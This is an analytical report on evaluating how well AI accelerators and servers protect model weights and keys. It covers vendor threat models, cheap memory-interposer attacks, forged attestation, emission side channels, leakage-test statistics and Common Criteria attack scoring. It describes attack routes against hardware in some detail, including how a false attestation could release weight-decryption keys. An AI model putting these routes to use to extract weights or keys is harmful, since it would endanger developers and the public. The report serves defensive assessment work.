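The SL5 draft standard calls for protected key stores in AI accelerators but specifies no leakage test for them. Even without a laboratory, an assessor can learn a good deal by comparing what manufacturers promise about the hardware with what researchers have extracted from it.

Confidential computing, which is on RAND's SL4 list, is the feature to ask about. In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) explains that data going out to memory is encrypted but data inside the processor stays in plain text. Advertisements for confidential computing can nevertheless give the impression that nobody can reach the weights. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes two companies that use it to keep the weights of voice models "encrypted throughout active inference", meaning while the models answer requests. In its platform security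 report, Intel (2026) advertises "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads.

### What the vendors leave out

Confidential computing on an AI server depends on its ordinary processors (CPUs) as well as its accelerators. For this, NVIDIA's accelerators (GPUs) need an Intel CPU with a feature called TDX or an AMD CPU with one called SEV-SNP. Both features isolate a virtual machine, a software-defined computer inside the physical one, from everything else on the server, including the cloud company's own software. SGX, an older Intel feature, isolates a single program.

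NVIDIA, Intel and AMD each publish a threat model. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) sets out NVIDIA's for two generations of its chips. Intel's is in the technical paper. AMD's is in a white paper on SEV-SNP (AMD, 2020), which the company still cites in its security bulletins.

| Product | Physical attacks | Side channels |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Covers "basic" attacks but not "sophisticated" ones | Blocks remote-management access, debugging ports and performance counters; nothing on power use or emissions |
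| Intel TDX and SGX | "Partial" protection of secrecy; none against replaying old data | Leaves timing leaks from caches to software |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Covers analysis of memory chips offline, but not attacks on the memory of a running machine | Leaves them mostly to software |

NVIDIA doesn't draw a clear line between basic and sophisticated attacks, but it does aim to stop anyone from using an interposer to get data or code out of PCIe, which links the CPU to the GPU, or out of DDR, the CPU's main memory. An interposer is a small device inserted into a connection to read or change what passes through. Nertney and Mandakolathur leave the protection of DDR memory to the CPU vendors. AMD excludes attacks on it while the machine is running, and Intel promises only partial protection. NVIDIA's goal therefore depends on a protection that neither CPU vendor fully offers, and an assessor who read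 only NVIDIA's document would miss this. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), which described the first version two years earlier, has the same goal and exclusions.

The links between GPUs need checking too. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that on Hopper, traffic between GPUs over NVIDIA's NVLink connection is unencrypted, although they also write that a GPU encrypts everything that enters or leaves it. Blackwell encrypts this traffic. With either generation, a protected virtual machine can have at most eight GPUs. A model spread over thousands of accelerators needs many such machines, and the developer has to protect the traffic between them by other means.

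Intel uses "partial" to mean that the protection holds against someone who sees the encrypted memory only once, such as a thief who removes the memory chips, but not against someone who watches it change. Intel's earlier white paper introducing TDX listed capturing memory contents among the physical attacks that TDX helps to resist. An assessor should ask which document a developer relied on, because the older one supports a stronger claim than Intel makes now.

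Programmers of encryption libraries normally handle side channels in software, by trying to write code whose timing and memory use don't depend on the secret. AMD also excludes "fingerprinting", in which an attacker works out what code a virtual machine is running. It reasons that the data is usually more sensitive than the code. That may be wrong for an AI developer, since the code that runs a model can reveal its architecture.

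### Three cheap attacks on server memory

Within about a month in autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that used interposers on the memory of protected servers. How serious such an attack is for an AI developer depends on what the attacker gets from it. An attacker who reads the weights directly needs nothing else. One who steals a key may be able to decrypt copies of the weights they already have, and one who forges proof that a machine's hardware is trustworthy may get the developer to send the weights to that machine.

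| Attack | Hardware | Access | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP servers with DDR4 memory | Inside the server, with privileged control of it | $50 | Protected data, and the ability to alter it |
| WireTap | Intel SGX servers with DDR4 memory | Inside the server | Up to $1,000 | The key that signs proofs of trustworthy hardware |
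| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP servers with DDR5 memory | Inside the server, with control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Keys of several kinds, and false proofs that outsiders accepted |

KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind Battering RAM, reports that its team extracted sensitive information from highly protected cloud servers, though it doesn't mention model weights. OffSeq's *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX ECDSA Key via DDR4 Memory-Bus Interposer* describes the key that WireTap exposed. Keysight (2025), which sells test equipment, says the interposers for these two attacks cost $50 to $1,000. According to Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*, the American WireTap team and the European Battering RAM team worked independently. That two groups had much the same idea at the same time suggests a capable attacker could have found it too.

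Server owners couldn't avoid the problem by buying newer memory. Intel confirms in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the DDR4 attacks were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors, but that the later attack extends to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6. Chuang, Seto and colleagues conclude in *TEE.fail* (2026) that their results applied to nearly all server hardware of this type on sale at the time.

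The equipment is within the budget of RAND's weakest attacker, who has $1,000. In 2020, AMD justified excluding attacks on running memory on the grounds that they are very complex and demand local access and resources. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work had put the cost of a memory interposition setup at about $170,000, and they built theirs for less than a hundredth of that. Excluding an attack because of its cost is poorly justified if nobody has seriously tried to do it cheaply.

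Getting to the server is harder. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a figure of three minutes for TEE.fail, but the attacker has to open the machine and control its operating system. A stranger would struggle to do that in a guarded data centre, but a technician or someone who handles servers before delivery might manage it. The Battering RAM interposer passed all the trust checks at start-up (The Hacker News, 2025), so staff can't rely on the server to detect one and have to look inside the case. Physical inspection on delivery, which the SL5 draft includes, and a rule that nobody works on a server alone would both be more useful here than against leaking smart cards.

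Intel replied that TEE.fail doesn't change its view that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD likewise announced no plans for mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). A month earlier, AMD had given the Battering RAM researchers the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), a bulletin that never uses the attack's name. A search for "Battering RAM" on a vendor's website could miss it, so it's worth searching for the researchers' names too.

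NVIDIA acknowledged the TEE.fail findings and was preparing a public statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. An assessor should ask NVIDIA whether it counts an interposer on the CPU's memory as a basic attack. NVIDIA's stated goal suggests that it does, which would make TEE.fail an attack that NVIDIA tried and failed to prevent rather than one outside its threat model.

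The CPU vendors' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud company's guards but not its software. It also reflects a tradeoff between encryption strength and capacity. Chuang and colleagues explain that the earlier SGX for PCs had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 MB, while the server version can protect up to 1 TB. A terabyte of weights would be about 2,000 times the older design's limit. But Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in current CPUs with an update, so servers already in use will stay vulnerable until someone replaces them.

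Confidential computing is still useful against the more common threat of an intruder who takes over a server remotely. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, notes that vendors promise protection even after a complete compromise of the operating system, and a remote intruder can't attach an interposer to the hardware. A developer can therefore fairly describe the weights as "protected in use" if it adds "from people who control the software but can't open the server". Without that qualification, the phrase also implies protection from insiders who can open the server, which vendors don't promise.

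### How a false proof could release the weights

A locked building may not help against a false proof of trustworthy hardware, because the attacker can produce it somewhere else.

In attestation, a server signs a statement about its hardware and software with a key that only genuine hardware should have, and an outsider checks the signature. A developer that rents servers can require this check before its key management system releases the key to the weights. Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They could use one of these keys to sign false statements for any CPU.

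They also passed the attestation check for NVIDIA's confidential computing while running AI workloads with no protection, and they did it without breaking into a GPU. They used an attestation from a GPU in a different computer, and the false proof from the CPU made that GPU look like their own. An attestation from a genuine, undamaged GPU therefore didn't guarantee that the workload was running on that GPU.

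If a developer's key system accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel CPU, an attacker with a false proof could get the key to the weights from that system without entering the developer's building or breaking the encryption on the stored copies. Nobody has reported this happening to an AI company, but researchers have demonstrated the false proof on current server hardware. The developer's setup alone determines what a false proof would release.

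Chuang and colleagues describe two defences that some users of this hardware have begun to adopt. One is to verify that the server is physically in a secure cloud facility, and the stricter one is to accept only CPUs on a list of those the owner knows to be in secure places. A developer can easily keep such a list if it owns its servers, but will need the cloud company's help if it rents them. An assessor should ask to see the list and ask what happens when a CPU that isn't on it requests a key. If the CPU gets one, the attestation adds little protection against this attack.

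TEE.fail also extracted ordinary signing keys from OpenSSL running in a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. The attack worked even though OpenSSL's signing code was written to take the same time whatever the key, which is the software defence that the CPU vendors recommend. This result would not invalidate a software library's FIPS 140 certificate, because the processor is outside the certified boundary.

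In another test, the researchers extracted a private key from one machine on Secret, a blockchain network for confidential contracts. That key gave them the master key shared by every machine that validated the network's transactions, which broke the secrecy of the whole network. An AI developer that gives every server the same key to the weights would have the same problem, because an attacker could steal the key from whichever server is worst guarded.

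### Flaws that need no interposer

Some attacks on confidential computing work entirely through software. Tom's Hardware reports that in one, called Fabricked, a malicious cloud company can alter a server's start-up firmware to read the memory of an AMD-protected virtual machine and forge attestation. AMD treats that firmware as untrusted in its threat model, so Fabricked defeats a protection that AMD promises. A developer that keeps weights in a virtual machine's memory on rented AMD servers should be able to show that it has dealt with this flaw.

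Vendors are more likely to fix a flaw when it falls within their threat model. AMD, for example, released mitigations for a flaw that let a malicious host interfere with a protected virtual machine, according to its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*. An assessor can then check whether the developer has installed them.

Vendors sometimes fix flaws outside their threat models too. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack that requires physical access and could let the attacker run their own code on AMD's security processor, which the rest of SEV-SNP relies on. AMD considered the attack out of scope but released fixes between November 2025 and April 2026, then published the bulletin in August 2026. An assessor checking in June 2026 would have found no public warning, although a fix had been available for months. Developers should install firmware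 updates promptly, whether or not the vendor has announced a reason.

Vendors give less attention to leaks through memory access patterns. A malicious host may be able to see which parts of memory a protected virtual machine uses, even if it can't read the contents. Researchers have built TDXRay to trace these patterns on Intel's hardware and SNPeek to measure leakage on AMD's. In its bulletins *TDXRay* and *SNPeek*, AMD classes the leaks as known, documented and out of scope, though it points to new protections in Zen 5. SNPeek is open source and runs on production servers, so a developer could test its own software without waiting for AMD.

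An outside review may not cover every known kind of leakage. Google examined version 1.5 of Intel's TDX software but left leaks of memory access patterns out of its assessment "despite the known risk". The review may be excellent evidence about programming errors, but a developer cannot cite it as evidence about this kind of leakage.

There is less public information about GPUs. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together how NVIDIA's system works from scattered and incomplete descriptions. The researchers could experiment on the one open-source component, but could offer only informed speculation about some of the others. They found weaknesses and reported them to NVIDIA. If outsiders can't examine much of a system, a short list of known flaws is not strong evidence that it has few flaws.

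### Reading weights from a chip's emissions

Researchers have obtained keys and false proofs from data-centre servers, but the best-documented case of reading weights from a chip's emissions involves a much smaller machine.

*BarraCUDA* (2023) attacked the Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer with a few gigabytes of memory, used in robots and cameras. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of side channels in AI chips, reports that the attackers had physical access to the device, placed a probe near the GPU core, already knew the model's architecture and chose the inputs. They recorded about 15 million measurements over ten days and recovered weights from the model's convolutional layers, which are common in image recognition.

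The survey concludes that commercial GPU platforms are vulnerable even when their software is closed. *BarraCUDA* supports this for the device it tested, the Jetson Nano, which ran closed NVIDIA software. This doesn't show that the same attack would work on a frontier model, where nearly every condition would be harder to meet.

| Condition | *BarraCUDA* | A frontier model in a data centre |
|---|---|---|
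| Device | One small board | Thousands of large accelerators, usually under heavy cooling equipment |
| Position of the probe | Next to the GPU core | Inside a guarded room and a closed server |
| Architecture | Known in advance | Usually secret |
| Inputs | Chosen by the attackers | Mixed with other people's requests |

A customer can choose some of the inputs to a public model, so that condition is the easiest to meet. But a busy service generally processes many requests together, and the chip's emissions reflect all of them.

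The model's size is a further obstacle. A terabyte of weights at one byte each is a trillion numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that ten days of measurement gave an attacker 10 million of them. At that rate, extracting the whole model would take about 2,700 years. Measuring 1,000 accelerators at the same time would still take almost three years, and staff would presumably notice that many probes. These estimates could be too high, because one set of measurements may reveal many weights at once.

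An assessor citing *BarraCUDA* in a risk estimate should take two more figures from the paper, the number of weights in the model and the share the attackers recovered, because "recovered weights" could mean one layer or the whole model. The assessor should also note how close the probe was to the chip, because a result that requires near contact is evidence about insiders and stolen devices, but very little evidence about attackers outside the building.

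A model's architecture is a smaller secret than its weights and may leak more easily. *BarraCUDA* cites earlier work on reverse-engineering the structure of neural networks from electromagnetic emissions. Knowing the structure would help a thief who has the weights but doesn't know how they fit together, or a competitor who wants to copy the design. The 2,700-year figure therefore shouldn't reassure a developer that treats its architecture as a secret.

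Weights may also leak through the CPU's encrypted memory. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted data. One line in a blog's timeline is weak evidence, and "extracted" could mean an exact copy or only a model that behaves similarly. HyperTheft is still the published result most relevant to the claim that confidential computing protects weights, so a developer making that claim should have read the original paper and be able to explain which of its own servers, if any, are exposed.

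None of these attacks read weights out of a data-centre accelerator. That is somewhat reassuring, but most researchers are also kept from trying because accelerators are expensive, scarce and poorly documented. The keys are a more pressing worry, because an accelerator's key store holds a secret billions of times smaller than the weights. If that secret leaks, most of the obstacles that the weights' size creates in the calculation above disappear. An assessor with a limited budget should ask for measurements of the key store first.

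## Testing for leakage and rating it against a named attacker

An assessor who asks a manufacturer to measure leakage from an accelerator's key store could get one of two kinds of report. In statistical detection, a laboratory checks whether the device's timing, power use or emissions vary with the data it processes. In attack-based evaluation, specialists try to extract the key and score how hard it was. ISO/IEC 17825 relies mainly on detection, and Common Criteria relies on attacks. FIPS 140-3 doesn't yet require either, but an AI developer can order both.

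### Looking for a difference

In a detection test, the tester has the device repeat one operation thousands of times with the same key and records its power use or electromagnetic field each time. Typically, one group of recordings uses a single fixed input and the other uses random inputs. The tester then compares the two groups' averages at every moment of the operation. If they differ by more than noise would produce, the signal depends on the data, and an attacker might be able to use it to recover the key.

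The comparison uses Welch's t-statistic, where A and B are the two groups:

t = (mean of A − mean of B) ÷ √(variance of A ÷ number in A + variance of B ÷ number in B)

The top of the fraction is the difference between the averages, and the bottom is roughly the difference that noise alone would produce. Cryptography Research, the company that proposed this kind of test in 2011, set a threshold of 4.5 in either direction. At any one moment, noise alone would produce a score that large about once in 100,000 tests, according to Whitnall and Oswald's *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*. A device fails if the scores from two separate sets of recordings cross the threshold at the same moment and in the same direction.

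The 2016 edition of ISO/IEC 17825 set 10,000 measurements for Level 3, with up to 6 hours of recording per test, and 100,000 measurements for Level 4, with up to 24 hours.

Suppose a leak scores 1.5 at 10,000 measurements. More measurements reduce the noise without changing the difference between the averages, so the score grows with the square root of the number of measurements. At 100,000 measurements it is 1.5 × √10, or about 4.7. The same device therefore passes at Level 3, which uses 10,000 measurements, but on average exceeds the threshold of 4.5 at Level 4, which uses 100,000. Noise typically moves a score by about 1 either way, so a leak with an average score of 4.7 would still fall below the threshold about four times in ten. At a million measurements the score would be about 15, too far above the threshold for noise of that size to change the result.

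A pass therefore holds only for the number and quality of measurements the laboratory took. A neighbour in the next rack who recorded one operation per second for a month would have 2.6 million measurements. With recordings as clean as the laboratory's, the leak would score about 24. With an antenna that picked up ten times as much noise, it would score only 2.4, so distance makes the leak harder to detect. But a buyer can conclude very little from "no leakage detected" without knowing the number of measurements and the position of the probe.

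### False alarms and missed leaks

In 2019, Whitnall and Oswald calculated how often the standard's test would give the wrong answer. They read the 2016 edition as accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm at each moment, which corresponds to a threshold of about 2 instead of 4.5. Saarinen says in *WiP*, a 2022 paper on testing quantum-resistant algorithms, that the edition kept 4.5. The test had a serious problem at either threshold.

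With the 5% rule, noise would flag the same moment twice in the same direction about once in 800 cases. The tester checks every moment of the recording, so a device with no leak fails more than half the time if there are 600 moments, and recordings of software can have 100,000. Whitnall and Oswald conclude that nearly every device would fail if laboratories followed the standard exactly. A threshold of 4.5 almost eliminates false alarms, but the test then misses more real leaks.

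To see how small a usable leak can be, they attacked encryption on three chips and measured the signal at the moments where the attack recovered the key. They give the size of a leak as the difference between the averages divided by the spread of the individual readings. The smallest usable leaks were around 0.04. (The leak in the example above would be about 0.03, counting both groups of measurements together.)

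Even with the lenient 5% threshold, a single Level 3 test has only about an even chance of detecting a leak of size 0.04 at any given moment. But devices usually leak at several moments, and the test has to detect only one. In an example with 30 leaking moments, the Level 3 test detected at least one 93% of the time, and the Level 4 test almost always did. With the stricter threshold, Whitnall and Oswald call the Level 3 sample "completely inadequate" for leaks of this size, while the Level 4 test is still likely to detect a leak if the device leaks at enough moments.

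Neither level would reliably find a leak of 0.001, because doing so takes about 52 million measurements. Such a leak could still matter, since researchers have successfully attacked protected hardware using up to 500 million measurements.

The committee responsible for the standard seems to have accepted much of this. In a 2021 working draft that Saarinen describes, the level sets the smallest leak that the test has to find, 0.04 at Level 3 and 0.01 at Level 4, where it previously set the number of measurements. The tester then calculates the number of measurements and the threshold from the error rates they are willing to accept. The draft also divides the permitted risk of a false alarm by the number of moments tested, as Whitnall and Oswald had recommended.

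This makes the test much more demanding. The old counts were 10,000 and 100,000 measurements. By Whitnall and Oswald's figures, finding a leak of size 0.04 takes about 81,000 measurements if a recording has 1,000 moments, only one of which leaks, and the risk of each kind of error is 5%. Finding a leak a quarter of that size takes 16 times as many, or about 1.3 million.

The published edition, ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024), lists updated test methods among its main changes. Its pass and fail conditions, in Annex A, may differ from those in the 2021 draft. Whichever edition the laboratory used, a buyer can ask what size of leak its test would have found, and with what probability. Whitnall and Oswald want evaluators to report both routinely.

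The 2024 edition also has a new introduction, which says that the test provides "low to medium" assurance and can't provide a high level because the laboratory treats the device as a closed box. It warns that an attacker with more resources can still succeed against a device that passed, using the same kinds of attack that the laboratory tested for.

### A pass at 100,000 measurements and a key from 2,000

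Some leaks don't show up in a comparison of averages, however many measurements the tester takes. Standaert (2018) gives an example. Many chips use more power when a byte contains more ones, and a random byte has four ones on average. If the fixed input produces a byte with exactly four, the averages match and the test misses the leak. A long recording makes a miss less likely, because the coincidence is unlikely to repeat at every step.

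Masking defends a secret value by splitting it into random pieces. An attacker may still learn the secret by combining the signals from two pieces, but ISO/IEC only requires laboratories to test for leaks that don't need such combinations. A masked device can therefore pass the tests and still be open to this attack.

This happened with encryption software from ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency. The software combined masking with a random order of operations. *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies* (Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues) reports that detection tests found no leak with up to 100,000 measurements, the number the 2016 standard set for Level 4. Bronchain and Standaert then attacked the software with fewer than 2,000 measurements and narrowed a 128-bit key down to about four billion candidates, few enough for an ordinary computer to try.

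They had considerable advantages. They knew the source code, had altered the circuit board to get a clearer signal, and had studied the chip beforehand while knowing both the key and the random numbers. The 2,000 measurements don't include that preparation. Still, the result shows that "no leak at 100,000 measurements" does not mean "an attacker needs more than 100,000", because a detection test searches for any difference anywhere, and an attacker who knows where to look usually needs less data.

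### Scoring an attack

Attack-based evaluation directly measures how difficult a product is to attack. The grade advertised on a Common Criteria certificate is usually an Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL1 to EAL7. Azouaoui and colleagues stress that a higher EAL means evaluators checked the vendor's claims more rigorously, but the product isn't necessarily more secure. The AVA_VAN (vulnerability analysis) grade is more useful. It runs from 1 to 5 and depends on which attackers the product can resist. The plus sign in "EAL4+" means the vendor added a stricter requirement, which may or may not be a higher AVA_VAN grade.

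For smart cards and similar chips, evaluators work out the grade with a points system. The EU's version is *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Evaluators add the points for finding the attack and showing that it works to the points for repeating it on a second device with the finder's instructions.

| Factor | Points for finding / repeating |
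|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; known to only a few individuals 9 for finding |
| Number of devices needed | Under 10 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 |
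| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke types 7/8 |
| Special samples, such as chips with known keys | Public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (finding only) |

Equipment normally counts as standard if it costs up to €10,000, specialised if it costs up to €200,000, and bespoke if it costs more. If any factor makes an attack impractical, the product gets the top rating against that attack, regardless of the points for the other factors.

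| Total for the easiest attack | The product resists attackers with | AVA_VAN grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic attack potential | 1 and 2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | 3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | 4 |
| 31 or more | High | 5 |

The attack on ANSSI's software is a good exercise in rating. The skill and equipment it required are fairly clear. The working time is less clear, so the scores below are based on the assumption that the attack took between a week and a few months to develop and less than a day to repeat.

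| Factor | Finding | Repeating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3–5 | 0–3 | Assumed, as above |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | An expert develops it; a proficient person follows instructions |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | The source code is public |
| Devices | 0 | 0 | One device |
| Equipment | 1 | 2 | A few thousand euros |
| Special samples | 0 | – | Anyone can run the software on their own chip with a known key |
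| Total | 9–11 | 4–7 | 13–18 altogether |

The software and chip together would therefore get a Basic rating at best. But another evaluator could reasonably class the measuring setup as specialised and decide that repeating the attack also takes an expert. That would give a score of 19–24, which could mean Enhanced-Basic. Under the rules, the vendor can challenge the score, and the certification body decides if the parties can't agree.

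The score also depends heavily on secrecy. Suppose a company sold the same design as a closed product, with source code that only certain teams could see and test samples that never left the building. If an attacker needed both, the score would rise by up to 13 points, to 26–31. The product would go from a Basic rating or none to Moderate or even High, although the chip would leak exactly as before. The extra points are justified if the attacker is a criminal gang that can't get the code or the samples. A developer worried about an intelligence service should probably subtract them, because such services steal designs and recruit insiders.

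The points for repeating an attack can be misleading too. They make sense for bank cards, where a thief has to attack each card separately. ENISA recommends giving no points for repetition if the finder has already obtained a master key that all the devices share. The same applies to an AI developer that uses one key for all copies of its weights. Without those points, the score for the attack on ANSSI's software falls to 9–11.

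### From points to RAND's attackers

RAND's attacker classes can be roughly translated into points. An OC2 attacker is a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. This attacker gets 9 points for time, 3 for standard equipment, and 4 or 9 for expertise, depending on whether "capable" means proficient or expert. The total is 16 or 21, so the attack on ANSSI's software is probably within reach, at least if the attacker can get hold of the device.

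An OC3 team of ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million could earn 13 points for time, 13 for expertise in several fields and 11 for bespoke equipment, or 37 in total. The top band starts at 31, so a chip whose easiest known attack scores 33 would qualify for AVA_VAN.5, the highest grade, even though an OC3 team might be able to break it. The two scales weren't designed to match, and RAND's ten professionals might not include anyone who knows side channels. But a developer shouldn't offer AVA_VAN.5 on its own as evidence that a key store can resist OC4 or OC5.

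The score would be more useful than the grade because the top band has no upper limit. It should be dated, since attacks get easier over time. ENISA expects to revise its equipment tables as tools improve and prices fall, and evaluators eventually stop awarding points for inventing a technique. If AI tools let a proficient attacker do an expert's work, the score would also fall by 5 points, enough to take a product from 33 to 28 and from High to Moderate.

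### Which kind of test to ask for

| | Statistical detection | Attack-based evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | At most 3 days of recording at Level 3 and 12 at Level 4 (2016 edition), plus preparation | About three person-months of testing for a new chip |
| Repeatability | Fairly good with the same inputs and similar equipment | Weaker, since teams may try different attacks |
| Dependence on skill | Moderate | High |
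| What a pass means | The test found no leak of a stated size in a stated number of measurements | The evaluators found no attack below the required score |
| What a failure means | The signal depends on the data, perhaps harmlessly | Somebody has a workable attack |

Leakage detection takes more skill than its reputation as a "push-button" test suggests. Saarinen shows this with quantum-resistant algorithms, whose private keys are closely tied to public information. If a tester compares a fixed key with random ones, the device may fail for revealing information that is already public. The tester has to construct inputs in which only the secret part changes, and laboratories will get inconsistent results unless they share those inputs.

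Attack-based evaluation comes closer to what an AI developer needs, but outsiders have to take more of it on trust. The industry group that decides which attacks evaluators should try on smart cards keeps its detailed list confidential. That makes sense if the list would help attackers, but it also means a buyer can't tell which attacks the laboratory tried. Even experienced evaluators can miss vulnerabilities, as they did with EUCLEAK in some 80 evaluations.

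Azouaoui and colleagues propose starting from the worst case, in which the evaluator has the source code, the keys, control of the inputs and, where possible, the ability to switch off defences. If an attack succeeds, the evaluator removes these advantages one at a time and works out how much harder the attack becomes. They argue that the worst attacker is easier to define than the "best practical" one, because opinions about what is practical differ and change. However, a vendor may have to hand over its most sensitive designs, and the result can look alarming even if no real attacker could carry out the attack.

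This approach seems the best of the three for the device that holds the key to a frontier model's weights, because a developer aiming for SL4 or SL5 already assumes that the attacker may have stolen the design. It would be excessive for an ordinary office product. A detection test shouldn't be the only evidence for a device that holds such a key, but it is still worth running on every new version of the hardware or firmware, since it is cheap enough to repeat and may reveal a leak that an update introduced.

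### Adapting the tests to accelerators and racks

Both methods can miss attacks that nobody has thought of yet. ISO/IEC describes some emerging attacks in an annex but doesn't require laboratories to test for them. ENISA says its catalogue is not exhaustive and encourages laboratories to look for new attacks, but an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product.

They can also miss leaks outside the area they cover. ISO/IEC 17825 applies at the module's boundary and covers only the moments when the device is using a key for encryption or a similar operation, so it doesn't test for emissions while a key travels along an internal connection. In an accelerator, the key may have to travel from the key store to the circuits that decrypt the weights, and the decrypted weights then go to the memory and the arithmetic units. The key store could pass while the accelerator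 leaks the key a few millimetres away. An assessor should ask for a diagram of everywhere the key and the decrypted weights go, and compare it with what the laboratory tested.

Testing for leaks of the weights themselves would take a new test design. A tester could compare recordings of one fixed set of weights with recordings of random sets, using the same questions. But different weights produce different answers, which the customer sees anyway, so the device might fail for revealing public information, as with the quantum-resistant keys. To avoid this, the tester would have to find sets of weights that give nearly the same answers. Accelerators also run many operations at once under complex software, and ISO/IEC says that pass criteria for such devices should differ from those for simple chips. Testing could sensibly start with the key store, where existing methods fit reasonably well.

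When testing a rack, the most important choice is where to put the probe. A measurement next to the chip shows what an insider could get, and one outside the shielded rack shows what a receiver across the room could still pick up. A laboratory could also record the power feed and the network cable where they leave the room. Testing the rack during normal work would give the most convincing results, but testing it with everything else switched off would give a safer estimate of the worst case.

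The smart-card points also need changes, because they assume that an attacker can buy the product and study it indefinitely. An attacker could do that with an accelerator on sale, but not with the one that holds the key. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) is probably a better starting point, because it adds a factor for the attacker's window of opportunity. An evaluator could assume unlimited time for finding the attack on a purchased accelerator, then limit the time for repeating it on the one that holds the key to what guards and inspections would allow.

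An attacker may still be able to take a great many measurements in a short window. AES, the standard encryption algorithm, works on 16 bytes at a time, so decrypting a terabyte of weights with one key takes about 62 billion operations. With a probe in the right place while the model loads once, an attacker could in principle take far more than the 500 million measurements used in the largest published attacks. A developer could reduce the number of times each key is used by encrypting each megabyte with its own key. The device would then use each key only 62,500 times per loading, but it might use the master key, from which it generates the others, a million times. If a laboratory tested the master key with 100,000 measurements, an attacker could collect ten times as many the first time the model loads.

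## Assessing a developer's claim to a security level

A laboratory report on a key store covers one component, but a developer's claim to protect its weights also covers its staff, software, buildings and suppliers. An assessor therefore has to combine many kinds of evidence and identify any gaps. A good starting point is the developer's exact wording, since the claim may be narrower than a reader would assume.

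### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends RAND's SL4 for the whole industry but doesn't claim that Anthropic has reached it. The recommendation covers models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons and models that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own, because if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. For models with the weapons capability, Anthropic itself commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, the standard it applies now.

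Even as a recommendation, SL4 may be too low for a model that can automate AI research. Anthropic wants developers to show that stolen weights wouldn't make anyone, including teams backed by top-tier states, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. RAND designed SL4 to stop most of those states' standard operations, but such a model would presumably attract their top-priority operations, which fall under SL5. Anthropic adds that the requirement depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, so it could call for more than SL4.

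ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards, despite the shared number. RAND intends SL3 to stop insiders as well as criminal gangs. Since May 2025, ASL-3 has not covered sophisticated insiders or any insider whom a state has compromised. Before then, it excluded only insiders who were both sophisticated and compromised by a state.

Anthropic explains that the weapons danger behind ASL-3 comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It argues that a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, is more likely to cause this than a theft, which only a few employees could carry out anyway. The argument is fair if the thief keeps the weights, but much weaker if the thief posts them online, since a single leak would then give everyone a model without safeguards. The Foundation for American Innovation says AI data centres have to expect attacks by sophisticated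 insiders.

If a developer's claim excludes insiders, an assessor should also ask who counts as one. If the term includes a cloud company's technicians, the claim leaves out some of the people best placed to attach a device to a server's memory.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), a list of public goals, says the company hopes and expects that its present measures will keep weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", but that it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Protection against "most attackers" is hard to test. If most attackers are amateurs, a system could stop 99% of attackers and still fail against every intelligence service.

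The *Responsible Scaling Policy* doesn't mention side channels, and Anthropic's other goals suggest that hardware attacks have had a lower priority. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company considered a study of confidential computing for the whole of model development, but by April it had chosen two other projects, including a small trial of working under extreme security. By October it had built prototypes, mainly to find out how much productivity it would lose, and it reported that it "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls". It has since added data centre physical security to a list of improvements due by July 2027, as it builds more of its own sites. The target is "a strong majority" of that list, so Anthropic could meet it with some physical items unfinished. A company can measure emissions without announcing it, so an assessor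 should ask whether it has.

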